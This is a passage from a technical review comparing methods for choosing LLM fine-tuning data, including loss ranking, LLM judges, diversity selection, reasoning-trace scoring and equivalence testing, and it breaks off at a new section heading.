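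Clustering beat random choice by less than a point on each benchmark, and the paper gives no spread for these runs. Poor coverage seems to explain why some rules fail badly, but the evidence that better coverage can beat random choice is weaker.

The coverage measure gives a higher score to subsets that copy the pool's proportions, whereas the clustering method takes one example from every cluster, regardless of size, and so gives rare material more weight. Drawing evenly from each source has a similar effect. It helped on Ivison and colleagues' lopsided pool but barely changed the average on their Tülu 3 pool, where the two kinds of random draw scored 74.7 and 74.6. Whether to copy a pool's proportions or even them out probably depends on how well those proportions match the intended use.

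### Whether a judge narrows coverage

Ranking examples one at a time can narrow coverage, whether the developer ranks them by a judge's grades or by loss. The judge's criteria may favour some tasks over others. If they favour detailed explanations, correct one-word answers to classification questions will rarely get top grades. Suppose a pool has 50,000 requests for explanations and 50,000 classification questions, and the judge gives its top grade to 30% of the explanations and 3% of the classifications. Keeping only the examples with the top grade would produce a subset that is 91% explanations.

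None of the large-pool studies measured this for a strong LLM judge. AlpaGasus removed a slightly larger share of programming examples than of the rest of Alpaca, but that is one category in one small pool. The closest direct measurement is in *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning* by Yang, Zeng and Yang (2026), a different group from the one that rewrote low-graded data. They calculated the entropy of each subset across skill groups, which is higher when the examples are spread more evenly over many groups. Entropy was 1.92 for random subsets, 1.45 for subsets with high quality scores, and 1.28 for subsets with high losses. If they used natural logarithms, these values correspond to about 6.8, 4.3 and 3.6 equally represented skill groups.

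By this measure, selecting for quality narrowed coverage, though less than selecting for loss. The paper lists a reward model, an LLM judge and information attached to the data as possible sources of quality scores, but doesn't specify which one the experiment used. The figure may therefore not reflect selection by an LLM judge.

A developer can limit the problem by taking the best-graded examples from each cluster or source instead of from the whole pool. An experiment to test whether the grades help would compare this with a random choice from the same clusters. Pandia and colleagues ran that comparison for perplexity and found no benefit. A judge might do better because it can distinguish a hard example from a wrong one, but these studies didn't test that.

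### Choosing within each training batch

A developer can select examples during training instead of ranking the pool in advance. At each step, the program draws a random batch of candidates, scores them with the current model and updates the model on only some of them. The scores stay up to date as the model changes, and the random draw gives every part of the pool a chance to appear.

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set*. (This is not the Chen who wrote AlpaGasus.) Each rule kept 64 of 128 candidates at each step. They trained models separately on general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, and averaged the four test scores over four runs.

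| Examples used at each step | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All 128 | 54.2 | 68.5 |
| Random 64 | 52.6 | 66.8 |
| 64 with the highest loss | 52.8 | 67.0 |
| 64 by reducible holdout loss | 53.7 | 68.0 |
| 64 by agreement between gradients (their method) | 56.5 | 70.9 |

Choosing the examples with the highest loss beat random choice by 0.2 points with both models, which is practically a tie. It did less damage here than in the tests on large pools, probably because it kept half of every batch instead of a fraction of one percent at the extreme. Choosing by reducible holdout loss scored about a point higher than choosing by highest loss, but still lower than using the whole batch.

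Their own rule, called LOOM, favours examples whose gradients agree with those of the other candidates. For a batch of $B$ examples with gradients $g_1,\dots,g_B$, the agreement of example $j$ is

$$c_j=\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{i\ne j}\langle g_i,g_j\rangle,$$

where the brackets stand for an inner product, which is large when two long vectors point in similar directions. A wrong response may push the model hard, but few of the other 127 examples push it the same way. The sum leaves out the example's agreement with itself, which would otherwise reward large, erratic gradients.

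To test this, the researchers replaced 20% of the responses with responses to other prompts. They report that 43.6% of the examples chosen by highest loss were corrupted, compared with 3.6% for LOOM. Either this experiment kept less than the usual half of each batch or the 43.6% figure is wrong, because keeping half would give only 40% on average even if every corrupted response were kept. Choosing by highest loss would be expected to pick more corrupted examples, since an answer to a different question is usually improbable.

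Selecting for agreement can reduce coverage. When Chen and colleagues combined the four training sets, LOOM gave too little weight to GSM8K, which supplied only 5% of the examples. They fixed this by comparing each example only with others from the same source. Loss-based and gradient-based methods can both treat rare material as noise, so a developer has to protect it deliberately.

### Effects on later training

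The tests above all use one round of fine-tuning, but developers often train a model again. Yang and colleagues studied fine-tuning in five successive stages: general instructions, mathematics, code, reasoning and safety. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters instead of the whole model, and each selection rule kept 25% of the data at each stage.

In the table, early learning summarises the model's performance in the first part of the next stage. Forgetting is the average drop from the model's best earlier scores. The last column shows performance on tests unlike the training data.

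| Selection rule | Current stage | Early learning on next stage | Forgetting | Unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 58.2 | 0.61 | 4.8 | 54.0 |
| Highest loss | 61.9 | 0.54 | 8.6 | 48.1 |
| Highest quality score | 61.1 | 0.57 | 7.5 | 50.2 |
| Widest spread of embeddings | 59.5 | 0.63 | 4.3 | 55.7 |

Selecting examples by loss or quality helped with the current stage, but the model then learned the next stage more slowly and forgot more of the earlier ones. Selecting a diverse set of examples helped less with the current stage but caused neither problem.

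A short calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a training step changes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta g$, where $g$ is the average gradient of the chosen examples and $\eta$ is a small number. The loss on the next task then becomes approximately

$$L_{\text{next}}(\theta-\eta g)\approx L_{\text{next}}(\theta)-\eta\,\langle g,\nabla L_{\text{next}}(\theta)\rangle.$$

Two subsets can reduce the current loss equally but affect the next task differently, because the current loss doesn't determine how $g$ aligns with the next task's gradient. If the chosen examples all push the model in a few similar directions, those directions may be useless or harmful for the next task. The effect was strongest when neighbouring stages had little in common, and loss-based selection could even help when they were closely related.

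These results need confirmation. The paper doesn't name the 8-billion-parameter model, lists only "candidate" datasets and describes an "intended implementation", so it isn't clear what the researchers ran. Choosing the highest-loss examples also beat random choice by 3.7 points on the current stage, but lost to it in most of the large-pool tests. A developer who plans several rounds of training could check for the effect by training a second model on a random subset of the same size at the first stage, then comparing the two models after the second stage.

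## Reasoning data, where answers can be checked

In most of the experiments so far, nobody knew which examples in the pool were wrong, so when a selection rule failed, it was hard to tell whether it had kept too many errors or lost too much variety. Mathematics and programming allow a cleaner test, because many problems have a known answer or a set of tests that correct code must pass. Researchers can deliberately corrupt some examples and measure how well a rule avoids them. A developer can also check answers with a program instead of an LLM judge.

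### Answer checking as a selection rule

The simplest use of a known answer is rejection sampling, in which a model writes several solutions to each problem and a program keeps those that end in the right answer. *Aryabhata* (2025) describes a model for the mathematics section of India's engineering entrance exam. Its developers sampled four solutions to each question and kept about 350,000 correct ones, covering about 100,000 questions. They rated each question's difficulty by how many of its four solutions were correct, and began training with the easy ones.

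Checking an answer takes almost no compute once the solutions exist. But the program needs a trusted answer for every problem, and it checks only the final answer, so a solution can pass because of a lucky guess or two errors that cancel out. If a model guesses blindly on questions with four options, about a quarter of its solutions will pass. The check also can't rank correct solutions, so a developer with ten of them for one problem needs another rule to choose among them.

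### Errors planted in GSM8K

Zhang and colleagues used planted errors to test the in-context approximation, which compares an example's loss with and without trusted examples in the prompt. They set aside 1,000 examples from the GSM8K training set as trusted data and corrupted 40% of the rest. The corruptions included removing steps from a solution, shuffling the steps, and having a weaker model write a new solution. They then fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models. The table gives accuracy on the original test questions.

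| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 75.28 | 80.52 |
| Clean data | 81.91 | 83.27 |
| Corrupted data | 52.75 | 62.40 |
| Corrupted, weighted by RHO-Loss | 79.50 | 81.16 |
| Corrupted, weighted by in-context approximation | 79.95 | 83.04 |
| Corrupted, weighted by one-shot score | 72.42 | 76.19 |
| Best 5% by in-context approximation | 78.92 | 80.81 |
| Best 5% by gradients (LESS) | 77.63 | 80.81 |
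| Best half of each batch by in-context approximation | 80.18 | 80.49 |
| Best half of each batch by gradients (GREATS) | 80.03 | 80.50 |

Training on the corrupted data left Llama more than 22 points worse than no fine-tuning. RHO-Loss, which compares the trainee's loss with that of a model trained on the trusted examples, recovered about 92% of the difference between training on corrupted and clean data. The in-context approximation did about as well for Llama and slightly better for Qwen. The one-shot score puts a candidate in the prompt and measures how far the loss on the trusted examples falls. It prevented most of the drop in performance, but both models still did worse than before fine-tuning.

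For Qwen, both methods that kept the best 5% and both that kept half of each batch avoided damage but improved the model little, if at all, finishing within 0.3 points of its score without fine-tuning. Five percent of this pool is about 320 examples, which may be too few to do much harm. The experiment had no random subset of the same size, so it can't show how much of the protection came from choosing well rather than training less.

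All of these methods also depend on the trusted examples. Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,000, about 13% of the GSM8K training set, and a developer who has that many could simply train on them. The researchers compared that approach with their own method on a different dataset, of questions and answers from Yahoo users. GPT-4o judged the responses from their method closer to the reference answers in 58% of comparisons for Llama and 57% for Qwen. The larger, noisier pool therefore helped there, but they didn't run the same test on GSM8K.

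### Plain loss and planted errors

The corrupted GSM8K experiment supports comparing a loss with a trusted reference, but it doesn't test ranking by a single loss. A rule that keeps the examples with the highest loss should tend to keep corrupted ones, because it selects text to which the model assigns low probability. The strength of this tendency depends on the kind of error.

Suppose a 200-token solution has an average loss of 0.30. Someone changes one digit, and the model gives the new token a probability of 0.01, where it gave the original 0.9. The loss on that token rises from 0.1 to 4.6, but the average rises only to 0.32. Reasoning in recent datasets often runs to thousands of tokens, where one error would hardly affect the ranking. Shuffling the steps should raise the loss much more. A wrong solution written by a weaker model could even have a lower loss than the original, because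 language models tend to assign high probability to machine-written text. In that case the lowest-loss rule would select the wrong solution, and the highest-loss rule would avoid it.

The most direct evidence comes from the experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which answers paired with the wrong prompts were more than twice as common among the highest-loss examples as in the whole pool. This supports the expectation for obvious errors, but a mismatched answer is far easier to notice than a wrong digit.

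A low loss doesn't guarantee that a solution is correct either. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that samples solutions, checks their answers, and picks out the incorrect ones with the lowest perplexity under the pretrained model. A rule that kept low-loss solutions without checking answers would choose these same solutions for training. The method instead trains the model to make them less probable, by adding a penalty of $-\log(1-p)$ for each token with probability $p$. The penalty is 2.3 for a token with probability 0.9 and only 0.1 for one with probability 0.1, so it falls mainly on confident mistakes.

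High-loss tokens in correct reasoning are often words that introduce or continue an idea, rather than errors. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) examines the 10% of tokens with the highest loss in solutions by two models. In DeepSeek-R1's solutions, typical examples were "Perhaps", "probably" and "Another", which introduce a new idea. In gpt-oss-120b's, they were words such as "Thus" and "yields", which carry the current idea forward. gpt-oss-120b's solutions also had a larger share of high-loss tokens, so ranking solutions by loss may partly sort them by which model wrote them.

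Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues included a judge, so their experiments don't show whether a judge removes more false examples than a loss does. They also didn't deliberately add unsafe responses. Comparing the two methods would require no training. A researcher could corrupt 200 examples in a pool of 1,000, let each method discard 200, and count how many of the corrupted ones it caught. The researcher could also count how many unsafe responses each method discards from a pool that people have already labelled.

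### Loss against a judge on reasoning traces

Developers now often fine-tune small models on reasoning traces, the long reasoning that a larger model writes before its answer. A pool may hold many traces for the same problem, so a developer can keep every problem and choose among its traces, as GRAPE does with responses. Two studies from 2026 compared choosing traces by loss with choosing them by an LLM judge.

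In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 models solve 5,000 mathematics problems three times each. Each selection rule then chose one of the 33 traces for every problem. The table gives the average scores of five trainee models on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Trace chosen | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
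|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 70.2 | 22.1 | 45.7 | 53.9 | 27.9 |
| Longest | 71.4 | 27.3 | 45.4 | 51.3 | 27.1 |
| Lowest loss | 73.4 | 23.5 | 46.4 | 53.3 | 28.9 |
| Highest grade from a judge | 73.4 | 25.6 | 51.8 | 59.1 | 32.8 |
| Lowest rank-surprisal ratio | 78.6 | 28.5 | 53.2 | 61.4 | 34.8 |

The judge's choices beat the lowest-loss traces for four of the five models and tied for the fifth. They also beat random choice for all five, by 3 to 6 points. Choosing the lowest-loss traces helped much less, and for Qwen3-4B it was slightly worse than choosing at random.

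Yang and colleagues argue that a model learns little from low-loss traces because they are too familiar, and that traces with very high losses are too foreign to learn from. Qwen2.5-7B scored 47.6 after training on traces by Magistral-Small, which had an average loss of 0.55. It achieved its best score, 52.0, with Qwen3-8B's traces, at a loss of 0.65, and scored 42.7 with GPT-OSS-20B's, at 1.36. The strength of the model that wrote the traces did not reliably predict how useful they were, as Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) had also found in *OpenThoughts*. Traces by the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 helped Qwen2.5-7B less than those by Qwen3-8B.

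Their own score, the rank-surprisal ratio, tries to measure both familiarity and novelty. A token's rank $r_t$ is its place when the trainee sorts all possible next tokens by probability, and its surprisal is its loss. The score for a trace $y$ is

$$\mathrm{RSR}(y)=\frac{\sum_t\min(r_t,100)}{\sum_t-\log p_t},$$

and lower values are better. A token that ranks second with a probability of 0.1 adds 2 to the top and 2.3 to the bottom, a ratio of 0.87. A token that ranks first with a probability of 0.9 has a ratio of 9.5, and one that ranks 60th with a probability of 0.001 has a ratio of 8.7. The score therefore favours tokens that the trainee considers plausible but wouldn't usually choose. It takes one forward pass, like a plain loss, and it did better than the judge for all five trainees.

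Across the 11 sets of traces, the share of correct answers had an average rank correlation of only 0.33 with the trainee's final score, compared with 0.49 for average loss, 0.52 for the judge's grades and 0.86 for the rank-surprisal ratio. Most of the models that wrote the traces were good at mathematics, so their error rates may not have differed enough to affect the final score much.

The second study, *LARK* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable to the judge. It also used 5,000 mathematics problems, each with 33 traces from 11 models. The researchers kept one or three traces per problem and averaged results on three mathematics tests and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. LARK is also the name of the score they developed.

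| Trainee | Traces kept | Random | Lowest loss | Judge | LARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 48.4 | 46.4 | 48.7 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 53.8 | 53.7 | 52.9 | 63.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 21.0 | 13.2 | 22.7 | 26.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 23.1 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 32.8 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3 | 34.9 | 34.8 | 33.1 | 43.1 |

The judge beat the lowest-loss rule in three of the six comparisons and lost to it in the other three. Random choice beat the lowest-loss rule in all six and the judge in four.

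Yu and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of five attempts was correct, which complicates these results. GPQA-Diamond offers four options per question, so blind guessing would solve 76% of the questions by this measure, more than any of their models did. High scores on that test may reflect varied guesses more than knowledge. On the three mathematics tests alone, traces the judge chose beat randomly chosen ones in all six settings, by 0.2 to 2.5 points. But for the two smaller trainees, the lowest-loss traces beat the judge's on those tests in three of four settings. The researchers trained only one model per setting, so differences this small are unreliable.

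LARK's lead is larger. LARK favours traces where the model being trained often fails to predict the next token but spreads the remaining probability over only a few alternatives. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average probability of the correct token was 0.28 in the chosen traces and 0.45 in the pool, so LARK tends to choose traces with fairly high loss. LARK and the rank-surprisal ratio therefore both depart from GRAPE's rule of keeping the most probable response. However, the tests of these two methods were run by the people who developed them.

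A judge can also choose among solutions that are all correct. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) took questions that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all eight attempts. They ranked the solutions either with a judge or by average entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about each next token, and treated the lowest entropy as best. They then trained the model to prefer the best solution to the worst. This is preference training, so the results may not carry over to SFT.

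On GSM8K, the model's accuracy rose from 67.8% to 75.5% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and to 71.2% with entropy. Ranking pairs at random left it at 67.7%. On long sums of additions and subtractions, where Hiss and colleagues used a different training method, entropy did better than the judge (22.4% versus 19.7%). When the small model judged its own GSM8K solutions under that second method, its accuracy fell to 55.4%. Its rankings correlated slightly negatively with the larger judge's. A weak judge can therefore do harm even if every solution it chooses is correct.

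### Entropy and length

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning*, proposed a score based on the few points in a trace where the model is least certain. At such a point, several continuations seem plausible and the choice can decide how the rest of the solution goes. If $H_t$ is the model's entropy at token $t$, and $T$ is the set of tokens with the highest 0.5% of entropies in the trace, the high-entropy sum is

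$$\mathrm{HES}(y)=\sum_{t\in T}H_t.$$

An average over the whole trace would hide these points among thousands of predictable tokens, but a sum grows with the length of the trace. A 10,000-token trace contributes 50 tokens to the sum, while a 2,000-token trace contributes 10.

The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base on seven sets of competition problems after training on different shares of a mathematics pool.

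| Training data | Share of pool | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 100% | 31.8 |
| Random choice | 20% | 23.9 |
| Intermediate difficulty | 20% | 23.3 |
| Longest | 20% | 29.1 |
| Lowest HES | 20% | 11.8 |
| Highest HES | 20% | 31.3 |
| Highest HES, computed with a 0.6-billion-parameter model | 20% | 30.2 |
| Highest HES | 80% | 34.6 |

Training on the top 20% of traces by HES almost matched training on the full pool, and dropping the lowest-scoring 20% gave a better model than using everything. Choosing the longest traces, which needs no scoring model, achieved more than two thirds of the gain that HES selection made over random choice, but training on them took more compute than training on random traces.

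The results were similar in other subjects. In science, the top 20% by HES beat the full pool. In code, as in mathematics, dropping the lowest 20% worked best. Li and colleagues compared HES with random choice, length and, in mathematics, difficulty. They didn't compare it with plain loss or an LLM judge, so the results don't show whether HES is better than either.

Filtering by length or difficulty doesn't always help. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), a project on reasoning about images and text, tested removing very short examples and filtering by difficulty, estimated from how often sampled answers were correct. Both filters lowered performance, which the researchers attribute to a loss of variety in the answers. They kept all 583,000 examples.

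### Variety judged after reinforcement learning

After SFT, developers often continue training a reasoning model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, tested whether SFT on varied solutions better prepares a model for reinforcement learning. Their selector uses fixed rules to label the steps in each correct solution, then turns the frequency, position and order of the steps into a list of numbers. It clusters solutions with similar lists and, within each cluster, repeatedly adds the solution least like those already chosen. For comparison, they also built subsets of similar solutions from the same pool.

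They fine-tuned OLMo3-7B on both kinds of subset, gave each model the same reinforcement learning, and then measured the share of puzzles that each model solved at least once in eight attempts. On puzzle types missing from the SFT data, the model trained on varied solutions scored 16.9 points higher. Over the whole test, it solved 1,133 puzzles that the other model missed, and missed only 53 that the other solved. When a single model had written every solution, varied solutions still gave an advantage of 3.4 to 6.2 points on ten mathematics benchmarks, depending on subset size.

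The explanation lies in how this kind of reinforcement learning works. The model makes a group of $G$ attempts at each problem and learns from the difference between good and bad ones, so it learns nothing if all of them succeed or all of them fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed group is

$$P(\text{mixed})=1-p^{G}-(1-p)^{G}.$$

A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has no mixed groups, so it can't improve. A model that solves each problem with probability 0.5 has the same accuracy, but it can improve because 99% of its groups are mixed when $G$ is 8.

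Zhang, Wu and Li looked for this effect in models trained on another pool, before reinforcement learning. The model trained on varied solutions had mixed results on 54.7% of mathematics problems, compared with 46.9% for the model trained on similar solutions. The model trained on varied solutions was also slightly less accurate. The sample had only 64 problems, so the difference in mixed results is just five problems.

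Comparing varied solutions with deliberately similar ones also exaggerates the benefit of variety, because most developers would otherwise choose at random. In tests on three public pools, including the OpenThoughts3 pool of Guha and colleagues, the selector improved average scores by 1.2% to 10.8% in relative terms over random choice and several methods that measured variety by wording, embeddings or gradients. The comparison didn't include selection by loss or by a judge. The selector took three hours to choose from about 2.1 million solutions on a machine without a GPU, while the embedding and gradient methods needed 64 to 232 GPU-hours.

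### Chance differences between runs

Results on reasoning can vary a great deal between training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. They first discarded generated traces with wrong answers, then scored the rest for structure. Traces scored higher for signs of backtracking and checking, continuous prose, and length, with backtracking counting most. A trace that tries an idea and corrects it would score higher than a tidy list of steps.

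They trained one model on the 15,607 traces with the best structure and another on 15,607 drawn at random. Before the test, they predicted a gain of more than 2 points. The first model scored 69.5 and the second 69.0. A model trained on all 62,562 traces also scored 69.5.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos's experiment doesn't support selecting data by structure, but its results are too noisy to rule out a benefit of several points. Their conclusion that data selection did nothing is therefore too strong. When they trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They estimate that reliably detecting a difference of 3.2 points would take about 40 runs per method.

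### NebulaExp-8B and the value of adoption

*NebulaExp-8B* (2026) describes how a team at the Chinese technology company ZTE combined these methods. The team started with 3.84 million public examples and had large Qwen models write new responses. Programs ran code against tests and checked whether responses obeyed explicit instructions, such as a word limit. For mathematics, a language model examined the reasoning and the final calculation, and software made further checks. When an example had no reference answer, a 235-billion-parameter LLM judge decided whether to keep it.

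The team then chose among the surviving examples using four measures: length, entropy, loss and IFD (a ratio of losses). It calls IFD its primary selection criterion. To see how much each measure contributed, the team selected 100,000 mathematics examples with a weighted combination of all four, then repeated the selection with one measure left out.

| Measure left out | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | IFEval |
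|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 29.2 | 76.5 |
| Length | 37.5 | 26.3 | 76.3 |
| Loss | 38.8 | 26.7 | 76.2 |
| IFD | 42.1 | 28.8 | 74.5 |
| Entropy | 41.7 | 29.2 | 76.2 |

Leaving out length lowered mathematics scores the most, followed by leaving out loss. Leaving out IFD barely changed them but lowered the instruction-following score by 2 points. One AIME question is worth 3.3 points, so even the drop from leaving out length on the 2024 test equals one and a half questions.

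IFD looked much better when the team used it alone. Models trained on the mathematics examples with the highest IFD scored 12.1 points above the reference model on AIME 2025, compared with 10.8 points for models trained on the longest examples. This result and the earlier, weaker one can both be true if high-IFD examples also tend to be long, because length would then supply most of the same information. The reference model was a finished version of Qwen3-8B trained on other data, so these gains don't show how much either measure improves on random selection.

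Whether high or low IFD worked better also depended on the subject. Selecting the code examples with the highest IFD lowered the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, by 6.0 points relative to the reference model, while selecting those with the lowest raised it by 0.9. The team suggests that code benefits from instructions that closely determine the response, while mathematics benefits from instructions that leave more to work out. Applying the usual high-IFD rule to a mixed pool could therefore improve mathematics but make code worse.

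Checking answers made a larger difference than including IFD. Of 100,000 examples the team had selected by IFD and length, 7,106 failed verification. Removing them raised accuracy from 28.8% to 32.5% on AIME 2024 and from 22.1% to 29.2% on AIME 2025. Scores also rose by 2.2 points on IFEval and 1.2 on LiveCodeBench, but fell by 0.6 on MATH-500, an easier mathematics test. The team concludes that data selection should put correctness first and treat other rules as refinements.

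The NebulaExp-8B team calls IFD its primary criterion, but in the team's own ablation, IFD contributed less to mathematics performance than length did. The team's use of IFD is therefore weak evidence that IFD is better than the alternatives.

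## The argument for preferring the simpler rule

Many comparisons between loss ranking and LLM judges have ended in differences too small to interpret. A developer may reasonably respond by choosing the simpler method. In full, the argument runs:

1. If two selection rules give equally good models, a developer should use the simpler rule.
2. Ranking examples by loss gives models as good as those from a judge's grades.
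3. Ranking by loss is simpler than grading with a judge.
4. So a developer should rank by loss.

The conclusion follows from the premises if "simpler" means the same thing throughout. It can mean that a rule takes less compute to run, leaves less room for tuning or is easier to repeat, and a rule can be simpler in one of these ways but not the others.

### Why simplicity might matter

If two rules produce equally good models, using the more expensive one wastes money. This is a reason to choose whichever rule is cheaper in a given case, but the saving can be small. At November 2026 prices, grading a million examples with the cheapest judge costs only slightly more than computing their losses with an 8-billion-parameter trainee.

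A rule with fewer adjustable choices also gives the developer fewer chances to overfit a benchmark by picking a version that scored well by chance. Suppose a developer tries 24 equally good versions of a rule, and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. On average, the best score will be about 2.1 points above that version's true level. To account for this effect, Domingos (2000), in *Beyond Occam's Razor*, proposed estimating a hypothesis's expected error from the search that led to it. On this view, a loss cutoff fixed in advance deserves more trust than the same cutoff chosen as the best of 24.

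Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, builds a general defence of simplicity on a similar concern. In that theory, a set of hypotheses is simple if it has a limited ability to fit arbitrary data. The errors measured on a large enough sample are then probably close to the true errors for every hypothesis in the set at once. A small version of this result applies here. If a developer tests $M$ models on $n$ questions, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every measured accuracy is within

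$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one. For the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K and $\delta=0.05$, this guarantee is 3.7 points for one model and 5.1 points for 24. The formula contains the number of versions but not the compute that each one takes, and Sterkenburg explicitly leaves computing out of the analysis. A judge with a single prompt fixed in advance is therefore as simple in this sense as a single fixed loss ranking.

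The remaining reason is that a simple procedure is easier for others to repeat. With the scoring model's weights and code, another team can recompute every loss almost exactly. If the judge is a commercial service, its provider may change or withdraw it. But a judge with downloadable weights avoids that problem, and under either selection rule, a developer can let others repeat the training by publishing the list of chosen examples.

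### Simple explanations and cheap procedures

The argument resembles Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler theories, but it concerns a selection rule, which is a procedure and so is neither true nor false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* separates two versions of the razor. Under the epistemic version, people should believe the simpler theory, other things being equal, so its defenders must explain why simpler theories are more likely to be true. Under the methodological version, scientists should adopt the simpler theory as a working theory, so its defenders need only show that doing so makes practical sense.

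The usual measures of a theory's simplicity also don't reflect how much work it takes to use. Philosophers distinguish elegance, which depends on how few and how concise a theory's principles are, from parsimony, which depends on how few kinds of thing it assumes to exist. These can conflict. For example, astronomers could assume an unseen planet, Neptune, and so explain the motions of other planets without complicating the laws of mechanics.

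Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, treat the resources a scientific model needs as separate from its simplicity, so a simpler model may or may not need fewer. Scientists sometimes train a large neural network to imitate a simple but slow model because the network gives answers faster. Similarly, in data selection, Wen and Mou note that some developers train small scorers to imitate a large judge. Such a scorer adds a component to the procedure but reduces the computation needed.

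Occam's razor does apply to explanations of the experimental results. IFD and DEITA have both beaten random choice on AlpacaEval. One explanation is that IFD finds difficult instructions while DEITA's scorers find complex instructions and good answers. A simpler explanation is that both rules favour long responses, which evaluators rate more highly. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues in a 2026 entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that such inferences to a common cause, when plausible, usually rest on empirical assumptions. The length explanation therefore has to be tested separately, for example by comparing win rates corrected for length. Even if it is right, it doesn't determine which rule a developer should use.

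Sober also distinguishes a "razor of silence" from a "razor of denial". When one cause is enough to explain an event, we can leave other causes out of the explanation (silence) or say that they are absent (denial). If a small study finds no significant difference between a loss and a judge, it justifies only the razor of silence. The researchers have no grounds to say that the judge helped, but they haven't shown that it didn't.

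### What it would take to show equal results

To show that two rules work equally well, researchers need an equivalence test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) traces the method to drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. Researchers choose a margin $m$, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and then run two one-sided tests, one in each direction, to reject a difference of $m$ or more. Both tests succeed at the usual 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-m$ and $m$.

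Suppose researchers train three models on data chosen by loss and three on data chosen by a judge. The average scores are 60.0 for loss and 60.5 for the judge, with a standard deviation of 1.1 within each group. The 90% interval for the judge's advantage runs from −1.4 to 2.4 points. It includes zero, so the difference isn't statistically significant, but it also includes a two-point advantage, which many developers would consider worth the cost of running a judge.

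The approximate number of training runs needed for each rule is

$$n=\frac{2\,(z_{0.95}+z_{0.90})^2\,\sigma^2}{m^2}\approx\frac{17.1\,\sigma^2}{m^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and the $z$ values are cutoffs of the normal distribution (1.64 and 1.28). This gives an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence if the rules really are equal. With $\sigma=1.1$ and a margin of one point, each rule needs about 21 runs. A margin of half a point would take 83. In the comparisons on small pools, Yang and colleagues trained a single model for each selection rule and Jiang and colleagues averaged three.

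The simplicity argument can manage with a slightly weaker result, because nobody would object if loss ranking turned out to be better. The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes a non-inferiority test, which asks only whether one option is not noticeably worse than another. If $\mu_J$ and $\mu_L$ are the average scores that the judge and the loss would reach over many runs, the premise becomes

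$$\mu_J-\mu_L<m.$$

Testing this with a one-point margin would take about 15 runs of each rule. A developer should choose the margin before seeing the results, since the verdict can depend on it. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), five of ten pairs of language models counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in loss, and all ten did with a margin of 0.03. For data selection, the margin should reflect how much the simpler rule saves. If a judge costs only a few dollars more, even a small improvement would justify it, so the developer would need a narrow margin and many runs.

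They also need enough test questions. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared two versions of one model, both compressed to use less memory. Their scores on 1,000 GSM8K questions were 0.58 points apart, but on 17.7% of the questions one version was right and the other was wrong. The scores were close because most of these disagreements cancelled out. The more often two models disagree in this way, the more questions an equivalence test needs.

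Singh calculates that GSM8K would typically need 1,184 questions to show that a compressed model is within two points of the original. This is too low because the formula accounts for the measured difference falling outside the range at only one end, though it can do so at either. The test therefore has a 60% chance of success instead of the intended 80%. Lakens's formula gives about 1,640 questions, more than GSM8K contains. Models trained on different data probably disagree with each other more often than compressed models disagree with their originals. If they disagreed on 20% of questions, the test would need about 4,300.

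Testing on more questions doesn't replace doing more training runs, because it shows only that two particular models perform alike. In Singh's experiments, changing the sample of text used to calibrate the compression reversed the order of two compression methods in five of eight cases. A different training seed could likewise reverse the order of two selection rules.

The existing evidence doesn't clearly show that the two methods work equally well. In their 2024 survey, Liu and colleagues rank IFD first for efficiency, meaning improvement relative to the share of data used, and AlpaGasus last. If correct, this would favor loss ranking on results alone, without an argument from simplicity. But the survey's ranking combines figures from different papers, fills some gaps by regression and uses each method's best reported result. When other researchers ran ordinary IFD as a baseline against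 methods in which a language model reads the examples, IFD lost 29 of 33 comparisons.

### Whether loss ranking is simpler

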